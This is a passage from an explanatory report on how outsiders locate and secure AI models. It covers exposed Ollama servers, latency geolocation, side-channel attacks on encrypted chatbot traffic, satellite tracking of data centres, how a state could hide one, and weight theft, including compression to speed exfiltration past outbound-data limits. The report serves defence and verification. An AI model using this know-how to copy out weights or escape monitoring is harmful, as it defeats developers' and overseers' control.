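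The total of 175,000 includes every host seen at any time in those 293 days, many of them only briefly. About 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the activity. If "most" means at least half of the observations, these hosts were seen at least 157 times each on average, and the other 152,000 at most 24 times. The total may be too high because home internet providers often change a customer's address, so some of the short-lived hosts may be the same machines counted again. It also leaves out any servers that were switched on only between scans. The figure of 23,000 is probably a better guide to how many open servers a stranger could rely on from week to week.

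In May 2026 the security company Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed, according to NewMaxx (2026). This is 70 per cent more than SentinelOne and Censys found in the earlier survey, but the difference doesn't measure growth. Cyera estimated how many servers were exposed at one time, while SentinelOne and Censys counted hosts over most of a year, and the two surveys may have used different tests for what counts as an Ollama server.

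The surveys can't be used to tell whether the owners knew their models were exposed. Ollama is closed to other machines by default, so somebody changed a setting on each exposed machine. But a person who wants to reach a model from a laptop in the next room may not realise that the same change admits everyone else. Strangers can then use the model for free, and they might also reach other systems through it. More than 48 per cent of the hosts offered tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other systems.

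Cyera published its estimate when it disclosed a flaw in Ollama that let a stranger read parts of a server's memory. The exposed data could include system prompts, API keys and other users' conversations, even if the owner thought the server was private. Ollama had released a fix on 25 February but did not identify it as a security fix in the release notes. NewMaxx writes that many operators therefore never realised they should install it.

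For most of these servers, an outsider can learn the network location, the probable country and often the model, but not the operator. A home connection's IP address identifies the internet provider, but only the provider's records link it to a household. SentinelOne therefore calls the servers an anonymous network, although nobody designed them to be one.

### Distance from response time

An observer who has an address can set a limit on how far away the machine behind it is. Light travels through glass fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. A request and its reply cover the distance twice, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the distance d in kilometres satisfies

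d ≤ 200 × t / 2 = 100t.

A reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must come from a machine within about 1,000 kilometres. The machine is usually much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and every router adds a delay.

Measurements from several places narrow the area. If a machine answers computers in Paris and Madrid in 8 milliseconds each, it must be within 800 kilometres of both cities. The cities are about 1,050 kilometres apart, so the machine must be where the 800-kilometre circles around them overlap. This assumes that the same machine answered both times, which the observer can sometimes disprove. If computers in London and Tokyo, about 9,600 kilometres apart, both get an answer from one address in 10 milliseconds, at least two machines must share the address, because no single machine could be within 1,000 kilometres of both cities.

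A quick reply proves that something is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light. But a host can delay its replies to make its machine seem further away, so a slow reply doesn't prove anything about distance.

The something nearby is often only a front end. A front end in Frankfurt can accept a connection within 10 milliseconds while the model runs in Virginia. To learn about the model's own location, the observer has to time a reply that only the model could produce, and that reply includes the time the accelerators spend computing. If the computing takes c milliseconds, the limit becomes

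d ≤ 100(t − c).

An observer who doesn't know the computing time c has to treat it as zero. If the first token arrives after 300 milliseconds, the distance limit is 30,000 kilometres, which rules out nowhere on Earth because no two places are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart along the surface. If the observer knew that computing took 280 milliseconds, the limit would shrink to 2,000 kilometres. But an error of only 10 milliseconds moves the limit by 1,000 kilometres, and the wait in a busy service's queue can easily vary by more than that.

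Repeating a very short request and keeping the fastest reply removes much of the queueing delay. Suppose the Frankfurt front end accepts connections in 10 milliseconds, which puts it within 1,000 kilometres of the observer, and the fastest first token arrives 60 milliseconds after the request. If the connection to the front end accounts for 10 of those 60 milliseconds, the remaining 50 must cover the computing and the trip from the front end to the model and back, so the model is within 5,000 kilometres of the front end. That would rule out Virginia, about 6,500 kilometres from Frankfurt, but leave all of Europe and much of Asia and Africa. Few large models reply so quickly, and with Amazon's worldwide option the next request might go to a different Region.

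The inference is much stronger when the reply has to identify the particular machine that sent it, which is the idea behind proposals for location checks on chips.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

An internet provider, employer or government watching a connection normally can't read what a customer and a model send each other, because the traffic is encrypted. The observer can still see the size and timing of each piece of data. Most chat services send a reply as the model produces it, one or a few tokens at a time, and the encrypted size of each piece is its length plus a roughly constant amount. If a reply begins "Paris is the capital" and the service sends each word separately with the space before it, the observer sees four pieces whose sizes are 5, 3, 4 and 8 bytes plus that amount.

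These sizes depend on the model's tokenizer and writing habits, so they provide some of the same clues that testers get from reading the text. Timing also provides clues. One model may produce a token every 25 milliseconds and another every 10, and some services produce tokens in bursts because a small model drafts several at once for a large one to check.

In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to recognise models from the intervals between tokens. They tested it on 16 small models and 10 commercial ones, over connections that included a local network, a remote network and a VPN, which hides the address a customer is contacting. They report that accuracy stayed high across these conditions. A VPN does little against this method because it passes packets on with nearly the same timing.

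Like the classifiers that read text, the method can identify only models it was trained on. The rhythm it measures also depends on the hardware as much as on the weights. Moving a model to faster chips changes the rhythm, and two hosts running the same published weights may produce different rhythms. An observer watching traffic to a relay could therefore mistake a change of host for a change of model. When traffic goes straight to a developer's own address, the observer already knows the developer and needs the rhythm only to tell which of its models is running.

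Traffic can also reveal what a conversation is about. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft recorded encrypted replies from 28 models and trained classifiers to distinguish questions on one sensitive topic, such as money laundering, from unrelated ones. With one target conversation for every 10,000 others, the classifiers for many of the models could be set to flag only real targets, though they then found just 5 to 20 per cent of them. That might be enough for a government looking for a few people to investigate.

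McDonald and Bar Or tested adding random padding to each piece, grouping tokens before sending them, and inserting dummy packets. Each defence made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. Padding every piece to a fixed size hides more than random padding does, but it sends more data. If a service pads the four pieces of "Paris is the capital" to 32 bytes each, they look alike, but 20 bytes of text become 128. Grouping the tokens and sending them every 200 milliseconds partly hides their timing, but makes the reply appear in bursts. Even then, a 400-token reply takes 8 seconds from a model that produces 50 tokens a second and 5 seconds from one that produces 80. To hide that difference, the service would have to slow the faster model down.

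## Where the data centres are

Network measurements can rule out distant places, but they seldom identify a specific building. Observers can instead look for the building directly, because the largest data centres draw as much electricity as a city and are visible from space. Outsiders can now establish fairly well whether a large site exists and how big it is, but they often have to guess who owns it and can hardly ever tell which models run there.

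The fullest public record of AI data centres is a free map published by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. The map covers 96 sites, whose computing equipment can draw 15.1 gigawatts in total. The largest by this measure, at 1,037 megawatts (MW), is Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI lists under both Amazon's and Anthropic's names.

### How Epoch finds and measures a site

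According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI usually starts a search with leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and directories. The New York Times, for example, alerted its researchers to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. Once they had read that some were in Madison County, they searched satellite images of the county, saw a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. They also found AWS and Microsoft sites by chance while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in an Ohio business park.

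The researchers then check that a building isn't a warehouse or a factory by looking for cooling units with fans on the roof or along the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. An ordinary factory can have any one of these, so Epoch relies on the combination. Free pictures from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres wide, sharp enough to show when builders clear land and put on roofs. To count fans, the researchers buy pictures with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

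Permits provide some of the details that the pictures don't show. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel generators pollute. The permit gives the number and capacity of the generators, and the application often includes the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, so the generators' total capacity is a clue to the site's size. This clue is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly have too few generators to run the whole site.

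Epoch also estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher there, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team wants to know a site's power first, because it can then estimate the computing capacity and the cost. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a site can't run more computers than its cooling can handle. Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how a unit's capacity depends on the number and width of its fans and the floor space it takes up.

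At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and their model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building gave the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies

144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW,

which differs from the estimate by less than 1 per cent.

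The cooling also has to remove heat from lighting and power supplies, so Epoch divides its capacity by an overhead factor to get the computers' power. It then multiplies the result by the site's peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), the ratio of the whole site's power to the computers' power at full load. Epoch assumes a ratio of 1.2 for companies such as Google and 1.4 for most others. If the cooling overhead in Omaha were 1.1, the computers could draw about 191 MW and the whole building about 230 MW.

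To estimate the number of chips, Epoch then divides again, by the power that each chip and its share of the server need. Epoch usually doesn't know which chips a building holds, so it infers them from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. A mistake about the chips can greatly change the estimated computing capacity. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, Epoch revised its list of the chips at a Huawei site in Wuhu, China. The site's estimated computing capacity fell from the equivalent of 97,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 53,000, while its estimated power fell only from 199 to 197 MW.

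### Accuracy and coverage

Epoch's cooling model gave between 77 and 118 per cent of the power figures Epoch had from other sources, such as a known number of chips at a site. This range probably makes the model look a little more accurate than it is, because Epoch had used the same figures to adjust it. A further analysis suggests that 80 per cent of estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so for a site estimated at 100 MW, the true figure should usually be between about 71 and 140 MW.

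The error can be much larger if the researchers misidentify the equipment. Epoch once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The researchers noticed because no building of that size could use so much power, so they might have missed a mistake that gave a believable number.

Epoch AI estimated that by 3 December 2026 its data centre map covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. At the map's launch in November 2025, Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the total. Much of the missing capacity may be in sites under 100 MW, which Epoch says are easy to miss and could add up to a significant amount. Epoch also has trouble measuring Amazon's standard halls,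 which can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. The map also covers few Chinese sites, with only three when it had 86 in total. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses Epoch's data, attributes this to the limits of what people can verify from open sources.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two sites in more detail. Its author had worked on Epoch's map, so it isn't an independent check on Epoch. At one site, in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the builder, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete. A satellite image from 3 April shows that workers had not finished the foundations, and the frame still looked incomplete in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images gave outsiders a reason to doubt its schedule.

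At the other site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Epoch's cooling estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW. Pictures gave more precise information about things people could count. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. xAI began removing turbines after residents complained.

The author concludes that satellite pictures are good for following construction but poor for finding a data centre when nobody has suggested where it is, because the buildings can look ordinary. Epoch's searches mostly support this, since the researchers knew the name of a county or business park before they started looking. Pictures can also show that a promised data centre hasn't been built yet. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* found some cleared land in February 2026 but no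 large data centre under construction at Lordstown, Ohio, one of the announced locations of OpenAI's Stargate project.

### Owners and models

A picture can't show who owns the chips in a building or who rents them. Companies can use non-disclosure agreements and shell companies to keep their names off local records, and Epoch says that AI companies' deals to rent computing power at a given site are often secret. Epoch therefore labels some owners and users "likely" or "speculative". In October 2026 it changed its listed owner of the chips at a site in Ulanqab, China, from VNET to ByteDance, and labelled the new entry "speculative".

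Epoch AI has needed insiders to correct its figures even for sites it had studied closely. Its *Changelog* records that in April 2026 a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was working at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, when Epoch had expected 600 MW by the start of the month. That month, someone familiar with Meta's Prometheus site told Epoch that five buildings there did not hold the 129,000 AI chips that Epoch had attributed to them, and Epoch cut its estimate of the site's final capacity by about a sixth. Epoch already had pictures of the buildings, but they couldn't show what was inside.

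Identifying the models is harder still. An operator can replace one model with another on the same chips within minutes, and nothing outside the building changes. An observer who knows that OpenAI uses a site can't tell from that alone which of its models runs there, or whether the chips are being used to train a model or to serve customers.

### "Hidden by Google"

On 3 April 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iran released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) identifies the speaker as a spokesman for the military's Khatam al-Anbiya headquarters, while many outlets attributed the video to the Revolutionary Guards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens 'complete and utter annihilation' of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* (2026), the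 video zoomed in on a patch of empty desert on Google Maps, with a caption saying that nothing stays hidden from Iran "though hidden by Google", then cut to a night-vision style view of the whole construction site.

Google's picture of the Stargate UAE site may simply be old, although Tom's Hardware repeated the claim that the site was hidden. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* dates the start of land clearing to 9 June 2025, so any picture taken before then would show desert. Google has used old pictures for years at a time. Data Center Knowledge's *The iDataCenter and the Eye in the Sky* (2011) noted that Google Maps still showed a town in Oregon as it had been before Google built its own data centres there in 2006. The Oregon case could also suggest deliberate hiding, because Microsoft's and Yahoo's maps already showed the buildings and the article described Google's omission as odd.

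According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), map censors typically blur a site or paint over it clumsily, which draws attention to it, and clear pictures are fairly easy to find on another service. Israel, however, has put fake farms and deserts over military sites on its official map. But Google did not hide the UAE's data centres in general, since the federation followed the construction at Ajman partly through Google's pictures, the latest from August 2025. An outdated picture is therefore a much more likely explanation for Stargate. The date of the picture in the video would settle the question, but neither w.media nor Tom's Hardware reported it.

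The site's existence had never been secret. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the Abu Dhabi campus in May. In October, Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) included a photograph of the construction from the Emirates' own news agency. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported that a speaker showed a time-lapse video of it at a conference in December.

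Accounts differ on whether the site's exact location was public. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), says that the site, near Al Dhafra Air Base, "was not publicly known". Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE*, a public directory, also lists the exact location as not public, but it has restricted all addresses in parts of the Middle East since the tensions began. Epoch AI (2025) announced in November, about five months before the video, that it had located and analysed the site, and its entry has a high-resolution picture from 16 November. Probably no official had published the location, but outsiders could find it. Iran could have found it the same way, so the video is poor evidence of unusual intelligence skills.

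### The strikes on Gulf data centres

Iran had already hit other data centres by then. On 1 March 2026, drones struck two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE, and another drone landed close enough to one in Bahrain to damage it. Amazon at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and fire, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that a day later the company confirmed they were drones and warned of a long recovery. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to equipment, and water from firefighting did further damage, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The damage disrupted banks, payment services and ride-hailing companies across the Gulf for more than 24 hours, and Amazon's services in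 the region had still not fully recovered in September.

Other reports are less certain. Iran claimed to have attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai. The city's media office called the claim fake news, but said a day later that debris from an intercepted missile or drone had hit the front of Oracle's building. Bahrain's interior ministry reported fires at company premises on 1 and 5 April but didn't name the companies or say whether the premises were data centres.

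Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the United States made these buildings targets by using them for its military. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, American forces run an unclassified version of Claude on AWS, but they did not disclose whether the strikes affected their operations. To attack Amazon, Iran needed a building's coordinates and reason to believe that Amazon used it. It didn't need to know which models ran inside, and the strikes don't show that it knew. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) cites the researcher Dennis Murphy's view that commercial data centres are large and fairly fragile and have no air defences of their own, so an attacker wouldn't need a detailed plan either.

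Amazon has long tried to keep such addresses private. In October 2018, WikiLeaks published an internal Amazon document from late 2015 that listed the addresses of more than 100 data centres in nine countries. The leak gave outsiders the kind of information that Epoch's researchers have to work out site by site. The list wouldn't have helped anyone find the Gulf buildings, because Amazon opened its Bahrain Region in 2019 and its UAE Region in 2022. But most of the addresses on it can't have changed much, because a company can't move a data centre.

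For the same reason, withholding new satellite pictures does little to protect a building that already appears in old ones. The satellite company Planet stopped releasing pictures of the Middle East in spring 2026 at the request of the American government. Many other providers also limited access, according to DW, to keep armies from using their pictures for targeting. These limits may have made it harder for Iran to judge the damage or find new military equipment, but they also made it harder for the public to check claims about the war, and people filled the gap with fabricated pictures. SynMax, which sells satellite analysis, used its own pictures to check a report about an Amazon site in the UAE. Its *Ground Truth Assessing Gulf Energy Tech Infrastructure After Retaliatory Strikes* (2026) found clear damage to the roof, but nothing like the total destruction some people had described.

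The strikes led the UAE to reconsider its plans. According to sources quoted in The Straits Times, officials now expect to spread most of a planned 26-square-kilometre campus over several locations. They are considering putting some halls underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains, with air defences. The developer, G42, said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters couldn't tell how close the government was to a decision.

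### Could a state hide one?

The UAE wants to protect its data centres from attack, and a state could use the same methods to keep a data centre secret. The difficulty would depend mostly on the size of the site. If each accelerator needs 1.5 kilowatts (kW) including cooling, a 100 MW site can run about 67,000 of them (100,000 kW / 1.5 kW).

| Accelerators | Power at 1.5 kW each | Example |
|---|---|---|
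| 8 | 12 kW | One copy of a large model, if it needs eight accelerators |
| 3,300 | 5 MW | One of the 20 halls planned at Ajman |
| 67,000 | 100 MW | All 20 halls |

The assumed 1.5 kW per chip is low for the newest American chips. Epoch's figures for a recent addition at Abilene come to about 2 kW per Nvidia chip before cooling. With another 20 to 40 per cent for cooling and other overheads, a 100 MW site could power only 35,000 to 41,000 such chips. The same calculation gives about 1.5 kW per chip before cooling for the Huawei chips at a site in Horinger, China.

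Satellite pictures would not reveal the smallest deployments in the table. A government running ten copies of a model for its intelligence service would need about 120 kW, which an ordinary office building can supply. Satellite searches are therefore little use for finding a particular deployed model. They are more useful for finding sites where a state trains a large model in secret or runs one for millions of people.

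An underground hall would hide the building but not the heat. Cooling a 100 MW site with water that warms by 10 °C would take about 2.4 cubic metres of water a second, as much as a small river. Satellites with heat sensors might detect the warm water or the air vents. The Federation of American Scientists suggests testing this with HotSat-2, a satellite launched in March 2026 that measures heat in pixels as small as 3.5 metres. Digging is also hard to conceal. Khazna planned a footprint of 100,000 square metres for Ajman, and digging a cavern of that area with a five-metre ceiling would produce 500,000 cubic metres of rock, or 25,000 lorry loads of 20 cubic metres each. A denser layout would need less digging, and a state could avoid most of it by using an old mine or a Cold War bunker, as data-centre companies in several countries have done.

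Spreading chips across many sites makes each site harder to notice. A state could put Ajman's 20 halls in 20 different towns, each drawing 5 MW, far below the size at which Epoch expects to notice a site. Performance would fall little if the chips only answered requests, because each copy of a model can work alone. It would fall more in training, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Every extra site also needs its own deliveries, guards and technicians. If each of the 20 had an independent 5 per cent chance of exposure in a year, the chance of at least one being exposed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent. The state would lose only a twentieth of its capacity to the first discovery, unless documents or employees at that site led investigators to the others.

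Disguising the data centre as a factory may be the best option for a site of around 100 MW. An aluminium smelter already has a large substation and a good reason to use hundreds of megawatts, so the extra load would be easy to explain. Analysts distinguish warehouses from data centres partly by their lorries and loading bays, and a state could add both. It could also ask mapping companies under its influence to alter their images. The federation expects that this would mislead independent researchers but not another country's military intelligence. None of it would deceive the people who install the chips, and the chips are conspicuous purchases. The equipment and construction for 100 MW of computers would cost about $3.8 billion at Epoch's average.

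If governments agreed to limit AI computing, they would need a way to find undeclared data centres. Researchers disagree about how much satellite images could help. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the images would be of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a site has, what type they are and how much power they use. The federation's author accepts that the images cannot show the chips, but thinks they can verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. She recommends them as one method among several, noting that the International Atomic Energy Agency has its own satellite team for nuclear inspections. Epoch is more confident, and says that cooling equipment is hard to hide and allows estimates "within surprisingly narrow margins".

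Epoch's record since 2024 favours its view on power over Heim and Pilz's, at least where the cooling is visible. Most of Epoch's sites belong to companies that announce their projects and file permits, so nobody has shown that the method works against a state trying to defeat it. Searching without a lead is also expensive. Good commercial satellite images cost at least $15 per square kilometre. At that price, covering a county of 2,000 square kilometres once costs $30,000, and covering China once costs about $144 million. Large states have their own satellites and don't pay these prices, but their analysts would still have to tell a few data centres from many thousands of factories.

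A treaty could make the search easier by requiring each country to declare its large data centres. Inspectors would then have a reason to visit any undeclared building with a substation and rows of cooling units, without having to prove what was inside first. They could also compare the declared capacity with records of chip sales, and location checks built into the chips might help trace any that were missing. Satellite images would still not reveal a few hundred accelerators in an office basement, so a limit that relied on those images could apply only to much larger sites.

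## Where the weights are kept and how copies escape

Model weights are files, so they are easier to move than the data centre that holds them. A copy works as well as the original, and making one leaves the original in place. Developers routinely make many copies, and a thief needs access to only one.

### One model, many copies

The first copies appear during training. A large model trains for weeks or months on thousands of chips, some of which fail, so engineers regularly save the weights in files called checkpoints and restart from the latest one after a crash. They keep some old checkpoints to study, and other teams take copies to test or compress. Backups usually go to another building, so that one fire can't destroy every copy.

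Serving customers adds many more copies. Each group of accelerators that answers requests holds one in memory, and a cluster normally keeps another in nearby storage so that a restarted machine can load it quickly. A developer that sells through Amazon has further copies in Amazon's accounts. Government customers may also need their own, because an agency whose network has no internet connection has to run the model inside that network.

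Small models are the most widely distributed. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 3 billion weights takes up 1.5 gigabytes and fits on a phone. Apple and Google put such models on phones so that some features work offline. They can encrypt the files, but the phone must decrypt them to run the model, and the owner can examine the phone for as long as they like.

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) advise developers to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems and to let fewer people access them. But developers have a commercial reason to make more copies, because each new cloud partner or Region they sell through needs its own.

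### Hiding, locking and imitating

A developer can protect a copy of a model's weights by hiding its location or by encrypting it. A secret location protects an unencrypted copy only until someone finds it, while an encrypted copy is safe even at a well-known address as long as its key is safe. Encryption works well for stored files, but no practical method lets a large model compute at normal speed on weights that stay encrypted throughout. The key or the decrypted weights must therefore be present wherever the model runs, which makes copies in use harder to protect than copies in storage.

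A thief might not need the developer's design documents. A reply in the online discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* notes that a weights file lists its tensors (the tables of numbers in the model) with their sizes and often descriptive names. This is an informal opinion about an unreleased model, but anyone can see the same kind of information in the files that Meta or Z.ai publishes.

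News reports sometimes call it theft when a company imitates a model through its answers, as in distillation. The laboratories that Anthropic accused of doing this to Claude through hidden accounts didn't need its weights. Models made this way have their own weights and usually perform much worse than the ones they imitate, and Anthropic can slow the copying by closing accounts. Someone who steals a model's weights, however, gets the exact model and can run it without the developer's filters or logs, and the developer can't switch it off.

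### LLaMA and Miqu

The best-known leak of weights was of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta had sent the files to many outsiders who promised to keep them confidential, so any one of them could make the weights public. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but too many people already had them. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each and fit on a memory card. That July, Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for general download.

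In January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that it resembled models from the French developer Mistral. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an older Mistral model. As with Ox Alpha, outsiders suspected where the model came from and the developer confirmed it.

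Neither leak required breaking into the developer's systems, because authorized outsiders already had the files. Later that year, Nevo and colleagues wrote that a model among the best of its time had leaked irreversibly at least once, and arguably twice. The break-ins and thefts made public since then mostly involve documents, code or access to a running model. A claim that Anthropic's weights leaked in autumn 2026 turned out to be false.

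### The false Mythos weights

In *numbat*, an uploader called burner22 posted files on Hugging Face under the name numbat. burner22 described them as an unfinished copy of Anthropic's next Mythos-class model, with about 14 trillion weights in 772 files totalling 7.72 terabytes, and said in the page's questions and answers that this was real.

burner22 gave several reasons to believe it. The name "numbat" had appeared in the source code of Claude Code that Anthropic exposed by mistake, in a comment about a coming launch. But thousands of people could have read that code, so a forger could have taken the name from it. burner22 also wrote that the design matched what people would expect of such a model, which a forger could arrange by reading what people expected. Finally, the files were consistent with one another, down to the rounding of individual numbers. A program that writes fake files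 can easily make them consistent.

The size was plausible too. The files supposedly used a 4-bit format that also stores one 8-bit scaling number for every 16 weights, which comes to 4.5 bits per weight. The number of weights would then be

7.72 × 10¹² bytes × 8 / 4.5 ≈ 13.7 × 10¹²,

close to the 14 trillion that burner22 described. Hugging Face displayed 6.8 trillion, which looks like a contradiction but probably isn't one. Two 4-bit weights fit in one byte, so a count of bytes gives about half the number of weights.

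Hugging Face's parameter count is no evidence that a model exists. The site adds up the table sizes written at the start of each file and doesn't read the numbers that should follow. The creator of *vacuum-16t* uploaded a "16.5-trillion-parameter model that contains nothing" as a joke, and it shows up as one of the largest models on the site.

People exposed numbat by regenerating its tensors from the file names, so the data almost certainly came from a random-number generator. Real weights come from long training on enormous amounts of text, and nobody could reproduce them from a file name. The test was also practical, because few people could have run the model to see whether it wrote sensible text. By burner22's own estimate, holding the weights would take about 85 of Amazon's AI chips.

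A more careful forger could defeat this test, for instance by altering a published model's weights. Outsiders would then have to look for signs of the original model, as in disputes over whether one model was copied from another. Anthropic could settle the question by comparing the files with its own, but a developer may not want to confirm that a stolen copy is genuine.

### Why the known thefts are a poor count

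The public knows of few thefts of weights, but the list would probably be short even if thefts were common. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became known because somebody published the files. A state or a rival that stole weights would keep them private, and the developer might never notice the theft because it would still have its own copy. If it did notice, it could stay quiet to protect its reputation or share price.

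A lack of public reports is consistent with anything from no thefts to quite a few. If each theft had a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance that the public would hear of none out of ten would be 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent. The 10 per cent is made up, and nobody has the data to measure the real figure.

In 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details about GPT-4, but the public didn't learn of it until the New York Times reported it in July 2024. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, according to a Reuters report that NDTV republished. In October 2026 a startup called Cathedral Systems claimed to have entered Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the data as including business contacts and basic account records. Neither company reported a loss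 of weights, and outsiders can't check either company's description.

Courts can compel people to reveal more detail, but only in cases that somebody has already detected. In 2024 the Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing more than 500 confidential files on AI while secretly working for companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The case is firm evidence that an employee could steal AI secrets on a large scale, though as far as the public record shows, he took information about the technology and not a model.

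### RAND's five security levels

"Secure" has little meaning until someone specifies the attacker. Nevo and colleagues therefore define five security levels by the attackers that a developer at each level should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
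| 5 | The top-priority operations of those states |

The report identifies about 38 ways of attacking a developer, with hundreds of real examples from other fields. Being vulnerable to one of them is usually enough to compromise an organisation. Only states can probably carry out about a dozen of them, which is why the step from level 3 to level 4 is so large. The experts consulted disagreed widely about what states can do, so the top levels are less certain than the lower ones. RAND offers the levels as a planning aid, not a formal standard.

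In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged that nobody could protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. They thought the necessary measures might take about five years to develop, or until about 2029 if work started at once. A model that serves the public has to be connected, so by this judgement every popular AI service was running below level 5.

Developers have since improved their defences, but it is hard to say which level any of them meets. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it said they were meant to stop most attackers, but not the most sophisticated state operations. That sounds closest to level 3, though it describes Anthropic's aims and doesn't show whether the protections achieve them. Some critics doubt that Anthropic could resist an attack from inside its cloud providers. Others have replied that all cloud customers depend on their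 providers to some extent and use many other controls to manage the risk, and that the critics haven't shown these controls are too weak. No independent audit has been made public, so both sides are arguing from general experience.

### Limits on outbound data

A model's weights are much larger than the text it sends to users, so the developer can cap how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights without interrupting the service. An intruder must then copy the weights out slowly, which gives defenders time to notice.

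A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes. If outbound traffic is limited to 1 megabyte per second, copying it out would take about 23 days. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 500 gigabytes and copying it out would take about 6 days.

The benefit depends on how good the monitoring is. If the defenders have a probability p of noticing the intruder on any given day, the chance that the intruder stays unnoticed for T days is (1 − p)ᵀ. With p at 5 per cent, an invented figure, the results are:

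| Bits per weight | Size | Time at 1 MB per second | Chance of staying unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 23 days | 30% |
| 4 | 500 GB | 6 days | 74% |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 1.7 days | 92% |

The last row uses a result from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Engineers who compress a model for customers need it to run quickly afterwards, which limits how small they can make it. But a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues conclude that heavy compression could cut the time needed to steal a model from months to days.

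Their evidence comes mostly from small models. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, then repaired it with further training. Its score on a general-knowledge exam fell from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent, where guessing gives about 25. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell much further, from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at 1.52 bits, but the researchers had given it far less repair training. They also found signs that larger models, including one with 70 billion weights, are easier to compress. For that model, they measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and didn't test its answers. Nobody has publicly shown that a leading commercial model would still work well after such compression, so the last row of the table is a possible risk for defenders to plan for rather than a prediction.

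A tight limit on outgoing data is also easier to apply to services that produce text than to those that produce images or sound. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. One megabyte per second would be enough for about 2.9 million such users, but for only about 56,000 if each also received one 1.5-megabyte picture a day. The researchers suggest keeping the machines that hold a language model's weights separate from those that produce images and sound, so that the language model's machines can keep a low limit.

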